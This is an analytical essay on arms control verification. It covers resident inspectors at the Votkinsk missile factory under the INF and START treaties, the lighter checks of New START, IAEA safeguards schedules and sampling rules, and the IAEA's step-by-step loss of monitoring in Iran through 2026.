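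Keeping inspectors at a factory gate took a lot of work. Within three months of the first team's arrival, 23 of the Americans at Votkinsk were employees of a contractor, Hughes Technical Services Company, including engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks. A few military officers were in charge. In a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a nurse who joined them in 1991 wrote that everyone worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building several times a week. To leave the compound, they had to ask 24 hours ahead, and the Soviet side often refused.

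The side that sent resident inspectors had to pay for their housing, food and medical care, and for any construction it requested. In West Jordan, near Magna, the Soviet inspectors chose a $1.6 million housing complex with a swimming pool and tennis court, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At Votkinsk, Soviet crews built three dormitories and an office, and in January 1989 the US Air Force sent ten cargo flights of furniture and equipment. Installing the traffic gates, cameras and other basic instruments took most of the first year.

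The Americans inspected other sites while keeping their post at the Votkinsk gate. In one tally, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the US On-Site Inspection Agency counted 452 of these other inspections since July 1988. Many fell outside the annual quota, because the treaty also let inspectors check each side's opening inventory and watch it destroy its missiles.

### The missiles that left without an X-ray

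For the first 21 months, the inspectors at Votkinsk did not have a working CargoScan, the X-ray machine for examining canisters. They had complete coverage of the gate, but they could only measure canisters from outside and open eight a year. Washington did not regard the monitoring system as fully operational without CargoScan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had to approve the machine's technical documents, finish the building that housed it and accept the operating procedures before it could start. In December 1989 the two governments signed a long agreement on such details. In January 1990 workers installed the last of the equipment, and American experts declared it ready.

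Soviet officials disagreed. In late February they raised questions about X-ray safety, joint operation of the machine and storage of its magnetic tapes. The question about the tapes, at least, may have reflected a fear that the images would reveal more than the treaty required, since the SS-25 was one of the most modern Soviet missiles.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came through the gate. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, and the Soviet side refused. The two sides agreed to leave it in a building on the American compound, under constant observation, while their governments discussed the matter. On the evening of 9 March, factory officials announced that the railcar was leaving, along with others that the Americans would not be able to scan. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs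 taken and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Two more missiles left that day after the Americans examined the railcars by hand but took no X-ray.

US Secretary of State James Baker protested to Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without making CargoScan less effective. The system was working by the end of March. Lifflander (2015), writing in The Moscow Times, called the "Votkinsk missile crisis" a rare low point in the treaty's history.

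Although the inspectors could not stop a train, they knew immediately that missiles were leaving without a scan and how many, and they had photographs and measurements as evidence. This gave Baker a specific complaint he could act on within days. A team that visited three times a year would have depended on Soviet records to learn that anything had left. The two governments could settle the matter quickly partly because both wanted the treaty to work. Negotiators were also watching Votkinsk to see whether the same method would suit a larger treaty on long-range missiles.

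### START and the count of mobile missiles

That larger treaty was the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, which the two countries signed in 1991 and which came into force in December 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* (2010), it limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The treaty assigned each type of missile an agreed number of warheads, whatever it really carried, so a verifier that knew how many missiles of each type there were could calculate the number of warheads without counting them.

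Satellites can count missile silos and submarines fairly well, but mobile missiles are harder to count because they can move or hide between photographs. All of them have to leave a factory first, though, and START provided for continuous monitoring of the production of mobile long-range missiles. Its inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, distinguished between "inspectors", who visited sites, and "monitors", who were stationed at the factories.

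The Americans could therefore remain at Votkinsk after INF Treaty inspections ended in 2001, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Under the INF Treaty, they had looked for a banned missile among permitted ones. START gave them the second task of counting the permitted missiles as they left the factory. If the count was complete and there was no secret factory, it gave an upper limit on the number of new mobile missiles Russia could have.

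START was due to expire on 5 December 2009, and the Americans wanted to continue the monitoring under its replacement. By then Votkinsk made all of Russia's intercontinental missiles, including the mobile Topol-M, according to RIA Novosti (2009). A source close to the talks told the agency that Moscow wanted to end the arrangement because Russian inspectors had not monitored a similar American plant since 2001 and there were many other ways to verify a treaty.

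The Arms Control Association's *START Stalls; Talks Continue* reports a similar Russian complaint about telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. Russia was developing new missiles while the United States was only rebuilding old ones, so an equal duty to share the data would in practice have fallen on Russia. In 1987 the negotiators had solved this kind of problem by letting Soviet inspectors monitor a factory gate in Utah. There was no equivalent American site in 2009, and the American inspectors left Votkinsk the day before START expired.

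The United States also had less reason to insist on resident inspectors than in 1987. The Congressional Research Service observed that after the Cold War each country might be more confident that the other intended to comply, and had noted earlier that both sides wanted something cheaper and simpler.

### What New START checked instead

New START, signed in April 2010, limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). It also limited deployed warheads, but no longer counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number. A missile that could carry ten warheads but carried only four counted as four. An inspector at a factory gate could not check how many warheads a missile would carry, because the factory ships missiles without them.

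Inspectors had to examine the missiles at their bases. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* describes inspections in which a team counted the re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads, on a single missile. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect their design, but each needed its own cover so that the inspectors could still count them.

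Under New START, declarations replaced inspectors at the factory gate. When a missile left a factory, its owner had 48 hours to notify the other side. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique code, and the two governments regularly exchanged lists of what they had and where it was. Inspectors visiting a base could check the codes there against the list. A missile that was not on the list, or was listed at another location, would be evidence of a violation. Each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year, and neither could interfere with the other's satellites.

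Such a system can be strong, because the owner has to prepare a complete list without knowing which part of it the inspectors will check. If one in 20 of the missiles on Russia's bases were undeclared, inspectors who read the codes of 30 missiles chosen at random would have a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one undeclared missile. But if Russia kept its undeclared missiles in a forest, away from its declared bases, the chance would be zero, however many codes the inspectors read. Resident inspectors at Votkinsk would have seen those missiles leave the factory.

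Critics in Washington concentrated on this gap. Two weeks before START expired, Senator Jon Kyl urged the government in a speech to find a way to continue its verification (Kyl 2009). A senior Republican aide told The Washington Times (2009) that without monitoring at Votkinsk, "Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles". Another person in the same article replied that the importance of the loss would depend on what replaced it. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, written after the treaty's details were known, listed the weaker checks on mobile missiles and the reduced exchange of telemetry as the most serious changes, and expressed particular concern about a secret force.

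Supporters answered that the choice was between New START and no treaty. During the December 2010 debate, a speaker in the Congressional Record (2010) listed the 18 inspections, the data exchanges and the codes. Citing General Kevin Chilton, the commander of US Strategic Command, he argued that without them the United States would know less about the number, location and status of Russian warheads. By then, American inspectors had been without treaty access to Russia's strategic missiles for a year, and rejecting New START would not have reopened the post at Votkinsk. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 to 26.

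The critics were right that New START gave less assurance about how many mobile missiles Russia was building. But this mattered less than it would have under the INF Treaty, which made a single new SS-20 a violation. New START set no limit on missiles in storage, so an extra missile was a violation only if Russia failed to declare it or deployed it beyond the limits. To gain a military advantage, Russia would have needed a large number of hidden missiles, together with launchers, warheads, trained crews and somewhere to keep them. Such a breakout would probably have taken years, much longer than the time between inspections, and satellites and spies would have had many chances to notice it.

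New START also let inspectors check how many warheads a missile carried, which monitoring at the factory gate never did. On balance, its lighter system suited the treaty's rules better than gate monitoring alone would have. Keeping both would have given the best assurance, because an independent count at the factory could have exposed a false list of missiles. The United States gave up that count because it judged the remaining risk tolerable and because Russia would not agree to the count.

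### After the inspections stopped

New START came into force in February 2011 for ten years, and the two countries later extended it to February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. At first the governments kept exchanging lists and notifications, but they could no longer send inspectors to check the lists against the missiles.

Ritter, who had been one of the first inspectors at Votkinsk, recounts in *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right* that Russia formally suspended the visits when the United States tried to restart them in 2022. Russia again complained about reciprocity, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. On 31 January 2023 the US State Department declared that Russia was breaking the treaty by refusing inspections. Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended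 Russia's participation altogether, and the exchange of lists then ended too.

A resident team might have kept working through the pandemic, because it would not have needed a flight for every inspection. But it would have been just as vulnerable to Putin's decision. The crisis of 1990 ended within a month because Moscow wanted to preserve the INF Treaty, whereas in 2023 it was willing to give up New START.

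New START expired on 5 February 2026. A few days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. If there was such a deal, little came of it. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits for a time, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two sides were not talking. Another Kommersant article, *Садитесь, тройка!*, contradicts the reports of a handshake deal, saying that since February the two countries have had neither a treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals nor an informal understanding, for the first time since the 1970s.

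In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date and announced no arms control talks. China still refuses to negotiate reductions alongside the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are much larger. Without a new agreement, the United States and Russia have no right to inspect each other's long-range missiles at factory gates or on bases.

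## Civil nuclear material: inspection intervals set by how fast a bomb could be made

A country that has promised not to build nuclear weapons may still run reactors and fuel plants, and it could turn some of the material in them into a bomb. For each kind of material, the IAEA has estimated how much a bomb would need and how long the work would take (the breakout time). It bases its inspection intervals on these estimates, whereas the negotiators of the missile treaties bargained over the number of inspections. By the middle of 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force (IAEA, 2025).

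### Eight kilograms and one month

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Most power reactors use low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further before using it in a bomb. The significant quantity for this is 75 kg of uranium-235, the amount contained in nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent.

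The agency's other estimate is the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes the state has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested all the other components. The estimate leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

According to an older edition of the glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection under these assumptions should roughly match the conversion time. This gives three detection goals.

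| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another fresh compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

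The one-month goal still applies. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of it in a July 2025 letter, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

These goals allow more time between inspections than a state may need to convert the material. A month is at least three times the conversion time for plutonium metal, much like the earlier example of a 10-day violation and a 30-day interval, in which a prover that knew the schedule ran no risk of timely detection. Even with spent fuel, a state that needed only one month and started just after a quarterly inspection could finish two months before the next one. The goals are adequate only if conversion would take longer than estimated, which may well be the case, since few states would have a secret plant tested and ready.

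### A year at a power reactor

A country might have one power reactor, which shuts down every spring to replace part of its fuel. The fuel comes in bundles of rods, called assemblies, that stay in one piece from delivery to storage, so the operator can keep track of the fuel by counting the assemblies.

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* is the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It requires the state to keep records of all its nuclear material for at least five years and to report every change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred. If a fuel assembly leaves the site on 1 March, the report may not reach the agency until 30 April. This is soon enough for spent fuel, but the state's reports alone could not meet a one-month goal.

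The main inspection comes during the spring shutdown. The operator takes stock of all its fuel and gives the inspectors a list, which they check by counting assemblies, reading identification numbers and taking measurements. The reactor is open, so they can also check the fuel inside, and they seal the reactor once it has closed. According to the IAEA, reactors increasingly run for longer, often about 18 months, before they need new fuel. If a calendar year passes without a shutdown, inspectors check everything outside the reactor and rely on the seal from the previous inspection for the fuel inside.

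Inspectors return in summer, autumn and winter to meet the three-month goal for spent fuel. They examine the seals, review footage from a camera above the storage pond and compare the pond's contents with the accounts. These interim visits are meant to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity. The annual stocktaking is also meant to detect the removal of small amounts throughout the year.

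Counting fuel assemblies would not reveal every violation. The country could put undeclared uranium into the reactor, leave it there until some had turned into plutonium, and take it out before the next visit. The count would still be correct. But the country would have to open a sealed reactor to do this, perhaps in front of a camera.

Unannounced visits are most useful at plants that a state can quickly rearrange. A centrifuge plant licensed to enrich uranium to 5 per cent, for example, could secretly enrich some of it further. The agency may send inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice to look at the equipment, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. The rules limit how often inspectors can enter and how much they can see, to keep the centrifuge design secret.

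### When a seal or a camera fails

The IAEA's sampling formula shows how much work a seal can save. If a store holds N items and a state would have to take D of them to get a significant quantity, the number to measure is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where β is the chance of missing the theft that the agency is willing to accept. Suppose that the pond holds 600 spent assemblies, each containing 4 kg of plutonium. Two assemblies would be enough for a bomb. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding that two were missing or had been replaced by dummies, inspectors would have to measure 411 of the 600. For a 20 per cent chance they would need 64. If a camera and seals have preserved continuity of knowledge since the last full check, inspectors can accept a lower chance from the measurements and do much less work.

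Low-enriched uranium is easier to check because a state would need so much of it to make a bomb. In a store of 1,000 drums, each containing 1 kg of uranium-235, the state would have to empty 75. Inspectors who measured 31 drums would have a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one. The state could instead take a little from every drum, so inspectors also measure some drums more precisely to detect small shortages.

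If the camera above the pond fails or a worker breaks a seal by accident, inspectors lose continuity of knowledge. The operator should tell the agency by the fastest means available. Under INFCIRC/153, the state must also send a special report without delay if the failure or broken seal has made it possible for someone to remove material.

Inspectors may then have to measure hundreds of assemblies instead of dozens. In the meantime, the agency can seal unverified material so that nobody can move it. If inspectors find signs of tampering, the agency treats the case as a possible anomaly, meaning it might indicate diversion. A camera breakdown alone would not justify that suspicion, although a state that wanted to divert fuel would have reason to make the failure look accidental.

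Some spent fuel is stored in heavy casks that are difficult to reopen. When fuel is this hard to remeasure, the agency normally uses two independent devices, such as a seal and a camera, so that the record stays complete if one fails. This protects against breakdowns more reliably than against sabotage, because a state that could defeat one device might also be able to defeat the other.

### Material that nobody can count

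Stocktaking is uncertain at plants that process nuclear material as powder or liquid, because some of the material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. The IAEA calls the difference between the amount in the accounts and the amount measured "material unaccounted for". This difference should be zero at a reactor but almost never is at a processing plant, so the agency has to decide whether it is too large to be an innocent error.

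The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.3 per cent at plants that make uranium fuel and 1 per cent for plutonium at reprocessing plants, which extract it from spent fuel. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the agency accepts a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm, an annual stocktaking there would have only a 1.3 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, barely higher than the false-alarm rate.

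More frequent stocktaking helps here because less material passes through the plant between checks, a benefit unrelated to breakout time. If the error were still 1 per cent of the material handled, it would be about 1.5 kg in a week, and a weekly balance would almost certainly detect the sudden loss of 8 kg. But if each weekly balance had a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 41 per cent. The agency calls such frequent balances near-real-time accountancy. The operator must estimate the material inside equipment that it cannot empty, so the real error would probably be larger.

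Even weekly balances would be nearly useless against a state that took 150 g of plutonium a week for a year, and tighter accounts could not solve this without far better measurements. The agency therefore also needs cameras, seals and radiation detectors on the routes by which plutonium could leave, and sometimes inspectors who watch the main operations. These plants come closer to having a resident verifier than any other civil plants the agency inspects.

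### The legal limit on inspector days

INFCIRC/153 limits how much routine inspection a state must accept. It measures inspection in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. It measures material in effective kilograms, which count material for more the closer it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more counts as its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment, so a tonne of uranium enriched to 4 per cent counts as 1.6 effective kilograms.

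The IAEA gives the annual limits as follows, where E is the largest of the plant's stock, its annual throughput and the most it could produce in a year.

| Type of site | Most routine inspection allowed in a year |
|---|---|
| Any site with less than 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactors and sealed stores | 50 person-days |
| Plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is more |
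| Other plants | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

For a plutonium plant with 100 effective kilograms, the square-root formula gives 300 person-days, but the limit cannot be lower than 450. The formula raises the limit only above 225 effective kilograms. At 900 the limit is 900 person-days, and at 3,600 it is 1,800, so four times as much plutonium allows only twice as much inspection. These limits are maximums, and the agency must keep the number, length and intensity of its routine inspections to the minimum needed.

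The limits largely determine where inspectors can be present continuously. Keeping one inspector at a plant for every eight-hour shift of the year would take 1,095 person-days, which the formula allows only if the plant holds more than about 1,330 effective kilograms. With 450 person-days, the agency could have an inspector at the plant for one shift every day and have 85 left over. At a reactor, 50 person-days would keep one inspector on site for less than 5 per cent of the year.

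Cameras and seals do not count toward the limit on inspection person-days, so the agency can watch a reactor's storage pond all year and still stay far below it. But INFCIRC/153 allows the agency to attach seals and install its own equipment only if it and the state have agreed on this in a separate document. Routine inspectors may also go only to agreed points in the plant. A special inspection can go beyond both those points and the person-day limit.

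### Fewer visits and more instruments

IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 sites. That averages about 11 days per site, including travel and rest. Keeping one inspector at every site all year would take roughly 34 times as many days. The IAEA reported similar totals for 2024, when it applied safeguards in 190 states.

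Most of the work is routine checks on what states have declared. In the 12 months to June 2022, Hiroshima for Peace counted 2,262 inspections, 676 checks of plant design and only 140 cases of complementary access. Complementary access is the right to visit more places than routine inspections cover, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site. It comes from the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that many states have signed.

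An average activity in 2023 took between four and five calendar days, again including travel. If a reactor's camera sent its pictures directly to the agency, making two of the three interim visits unnecessary, the agency might save about nine inspector days a year. The IAEA lists less inspection among the benefits of remote transmission, along with better planning and quicker repairs, but does not estimate the saving. The agency would also have to pay for the equipment, protect the data from forgery and have someone review the pictures. The saving is probably largest at remote sites with little to inspect, where inspectors spend most of their time travelling.

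The IAEA also allows short-notice random inspections to replace simultaneous inspections of several fuel plants. Simultaneous inspections are meant to stop plants lending each other uranium, but they need a separate team for each plant. If inspections are random and at short notice, the plants do not know when to move the uranium. Suppose a plant files false figures in its electronic mailbox on 20 of its 250 working days. Five random visits would have about a one in three chance of falling on at least one of those days. Such a visit would expose the false figure only if inspectors could still recognise it when they arrived.

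### One schedule for everyone or a plan for each state

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history of safeguards into three approaches. The first concentrated on individual plants, the second combined old and new inspection rights from about 2000, and the third, introduced in 2004, considers each state as a whole. The dispute over the third approach is about whether two countries with the same reactor should receive the same number of visits.

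Under the plant-by-plant approach, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up standard criteria between 1988 and 1995 for how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of plant. The agency assumed that any state might have the hidden means to turn diverted material into a bomb. This assumption is cautious, but it directs inspectors to wherever there is most declared material, even if the country has nowhere to process it. In the 1990s the agency discovered nuclear activities at undeclared sites in some states, which inspectors would probably not have found by visiting declared plants, however often they went.

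The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors more information and access. If a state has accepted it and the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden activities anywhere in the country, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then inspect some declared plants less often. This follows from the definition of conversion time, because a state with no secret reprocessing plant would have to build one before it could use its spent fuel, so its real breakout time is longer than the standard estimate. But a state that managed to hide such a plant would also benefit from fewer visits to its reactors.

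The state-level approach extends this reasoning to every country. Analysts list the plausible ways a state could obtain one significant quantity. For example, it might take declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and make the metal at a hidden site. The analysts then decide which steps the agency most needs to detect and how often inspectors should visit to detect them. In planning, they also consider six factors, including the state's technical abilities, its legal agreements, its system of accounting for nuclear material and how well it cooperates with inspectors.

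A uniform schedule has a political advantage because every government can see that it is treated the same as its neighbours. This is harder to check with individual plans because they are internal IAEA documents, although the agency consults each state about inspections on its territory. The agency also uses information from other governments, so a state that received more visits than its neighbour might suspect that a rival had influenced the decision.

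The IAEA maintains that the approach gives neither side new rights or obligations. It describes the six factors as objective and the list as complete, and its analysis considers what a state could technically do, not what it intends. This response deals fairly well with the legal objection, since the limits in INFCIRC/153 still apply, but it is less convincing on fairness. Analysts can establish whether a country has a reprocessing plant, but how well the country cooperates is partly a matter of opinion, and a state cannot compare its score with anyone else's. Publishing more about the method would help. Even the EU (2026), which supports the approach, told the agency's board in June that it looked forward to more information.

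According to the same statement, 75 states had the broader conclusion, and the agency was still evaluating 63 others that had the necessary agreements. Ukraine did not receive the conclusion for 2025. The agency had found no cause for concern there, but it could not verify some of the declared material because of conditions outside Ukraine's control. A state without the conclusion does not qualify for the lighter schedule, even if it has behaved well.

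## Iran: continuous monitoring agreed in 2015 and lost in stages

From January 2016 to February 2021, the IAEA watched Iran's nuclear programme much more closely than ordinary safeguards allow. Iran had accepted this in return for relief from economic sanctions under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a 2015 deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. By November 2026 inspectors were visiting only one Iranian site, a power station, and the agency did not know the whereabouts of some highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs.

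Under the deal, Iran could keep about 202 kg of enriched uranium, none of it containing more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*. Inspectors can check limits like these at declared plants under ordinary safeguards. Much of the extra monitoring was meant to detect enrichment elsewhere.

### Counting centrifuges

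A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate out uranium-235. The deal let the IAEA monitor the supply of both. Cameras in Iranian workshops recorded the production of rotor tubes, the part of a centrifuge that spins, and of bellows, the flexible joints that some rotors need. Other cameras monitored the centrifuges in storage, to ensure that Iran took out only what it needed to replace broken ones. The agency also monitored the production of uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment, and of heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium and make plutonium.

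The cameras in the workshops served the same purpose as the inspectors at the factory gate in Votkinsk. If the IAEA knew how many rotors Iran had made, it had an upper limit on the number of new centrifuges in the country. If it found all the rotors in declared halls and stores, there were none left for a secret plant. The method would fail only if Iran had a workshop that the agency didn't know about, or bought centrifuges abroad.

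At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, an online enrichment monitor measured the uranium's enrichment level while the centrifuges were running. Inspectors could ask for access to the enrichment plants every day. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors access to more places.

According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the extra work cost an estimated €9.8 million a year, or about €27,000 a day for the whole country. Of this, €2.3 million was for inspectors and €3.2 million was for the Additional Protocol. Contributions from outside the agency's regular budget covered the other €4.3 million. By August 2025 the IAEA (2025) had raised the estimate to €10.4 million, although Iran had long since stopped allowing most of the work.

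The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In May 2019 Iran said it would no longer respect the limit on its stock of enriched uranium, and in July the IAEA confirmed that Iran had exceeded the limit. The monitoring detected the violation promptly, as intended, but Iran had announced it in advance and had already lost much of what it stood to gain by complying. Over the next six years the agency lost its ability to monitor the programme in three steps.

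| Period | Centrifuge workshops | Enrichment plants |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Cameras record, and the IAEA sees the data | Inspectors may come daily on request |
| February 2021 to June 2022 | Cameras record, but the data stay sealed in Iran | Regular visits, but no right to come daily |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | No cameras until May 2023, then some at Isfahan whose data the IAEA cannot see | Regular visits |
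| Since June 2025 | No access | No visits |

### Recordings that the IAEA could not watch

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra measures, though its ordinary safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, continued. Two days earlier, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on a stopgap. Cameras and other instruments would keep recording, but the data would stay in Iran under IAEA seal, and the agency would see them only if the deal came back into effect and Iran got its sanctions relief. The agency therefore kept its coverage of the workshops but could no longer say when, or whether, it would see the data.

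Sealing the recordings was better than switching the cameras off, because the IAEA could have opened them and checked Iran's account of the missing months if the talks on restoring the deal had succeeded. But Iran decided whether to release the recordings. If it had made centrifuges for a secret plant in front of a camera, it could have refused to hand over the data. Sealed recordings deter a prover only if it would lose something by refusing to release them. Iran would have lost the sanctions relief on offer, but it had less and less to lose as the prospect of a restored deal faded.

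The equipment also needed a visit from inspectors at least every three months to service it and replace the data storage. The stopgap lasted three months at first, and a one-month extension ran out on 24 June 2021. The Arms Control Association reported that Iran did not then confirm that the arrangement was still in force or answer requests to service the equipment. By early September the service was overdue. Iran could have ended the continuous record simply by not responding to these requests. Servicing later resumed, and in June 2022 the IAEA wrote that Iran had been allowing it at the necessary intervals.

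The worst gap in this period was at Karaj, where Iran made centrifuge parts in a workshop with four IAEA cameras. After an incident at the workshop in June 2021, reportedly an attack, Iran took the cameras down. When inspectors saw them on 4 September, two were intact, one was badly damaged, and one was in pieces, with its data storage and recording unit missing from the debris. Iran did not let the agency install new cameras until December.

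For about six months, nothing had recorded what happened in the workshop, so the IAEA could not be certain that Iran had made no parts there. The missing storage may have burned, or someone may have removed it. The agency had no simple way to settle the doubt by measuring again. It concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge of rotor and bellows production. It could still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the surviving recordings.

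### The removal of the cameras

On 8 June 2022 Iran asked the IAEA to remove all the equipment that went beyond its ordinary safeguards agreement. Over the next three days inspectors removed 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at the heavy water plant. They stored the equipment and the recordings in Iran under seal.

The IAEA estimated that if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks, and the old recordings stayed sealed, it might still be able to judge whether Iran's declarations were consistent. After a longer interruption, it would need much stricter measures. By September more than 12 weeks had passed, and by November five months. In May 2023 the agency reinstalled cameras at the Isfahan workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, but Iran did not let it see the recordings.

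Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and recorded which groups of centrifuges were running and what Iran was feeding into them. They could measure the enriched uranium only after Iran had removed it from the equipment, and relied on estimates for the rest. These visits allowed the agency to track the growth of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, from 10 kg in September 2021 to more than 400 kg in June 2025. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and getting there from 60 per cent takes little further enrichment.

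Periodic inspection outlasted continuous monitoring partly because it had a firmer legal basis. Iran regarded the cameras as a voluntary measure under a deal that the United States had abandoned, whereas an agreement linked to the Non-Proliferation Treaty required it to accept inspections. But the inspectors could check only the centrifuges and uranium that Iran showed them. From 2021 on, the IAEA could measure Iran's declared uranium stock fairly well but knew less and less about how many centrifuges Iran had.

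### After the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA arranged to inspect it the next day. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on the morning of 13 June, and the inspection never took place. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency had been conducting inspections almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, but it stopped its work in Iran when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month.

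On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, including at the bombed sites. On 20 November the agency's Board of Governors passed a resolution asking for information on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

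The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) gives the agency's last figures. The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' past operating records. The stock contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran also had about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium in the same chemical form.

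Much of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was in tunnels at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says the stock probably survived the strikes. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the tunnel entrance. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying, and Iran refused a request to inspect the tunnels. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

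A settlement briefly seemed possible that summer. The American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian version of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026. A final agreement was to settle what would happen to the uranium, which might be diluted in Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks after the signing, President Donald Trump declared the memorandum over. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

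In its November report, the IAEA said it still could not verify the amount, location or condition of the uranium. It wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, meaning that it could not tell whether Iran had diverted any. The agency should normally check such material every month, so by then it had missed about 17 checks in a row.

The IAEA knew even less about the new plant at Isfahan. It did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Until February 2021, Iran followed a rule that requires a state to declare a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA maintains that the rule is still binding. If Iran had kept following it, inspectors would probably have seen the plant long before the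 bombing.

In autumn 2026 inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched uranium from Russia. They had no access to the Tehran research reactor or the other declared sites left undamaged by the strikes of June 2025. At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, repeated that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat while it refused to condemn the attacks on them (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

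### Why new cameras would not close the gap

Even if Iran let the IAEA restore all its cameras and see their data, the cameras could not show what had happened while they were missing. In November 2022 the agency set out how it would try to reconstruct that period. First it would check that the sealed recordings from before June 2022 were genuine and complete, and compare them with Iran's declarations. Iran would also have to hand over its own production records, and inspectors would look for inconsistencies in them, using their wider rights of access under the Additional Protocol.

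After only five months without cameras, the agency wrote that even if all this went well, it expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had. It could eventually establish a new baseline, an agreed inventory from which to restart monitoring. But it would not be able to rule out that Iran had been much more active during the gap than before it.

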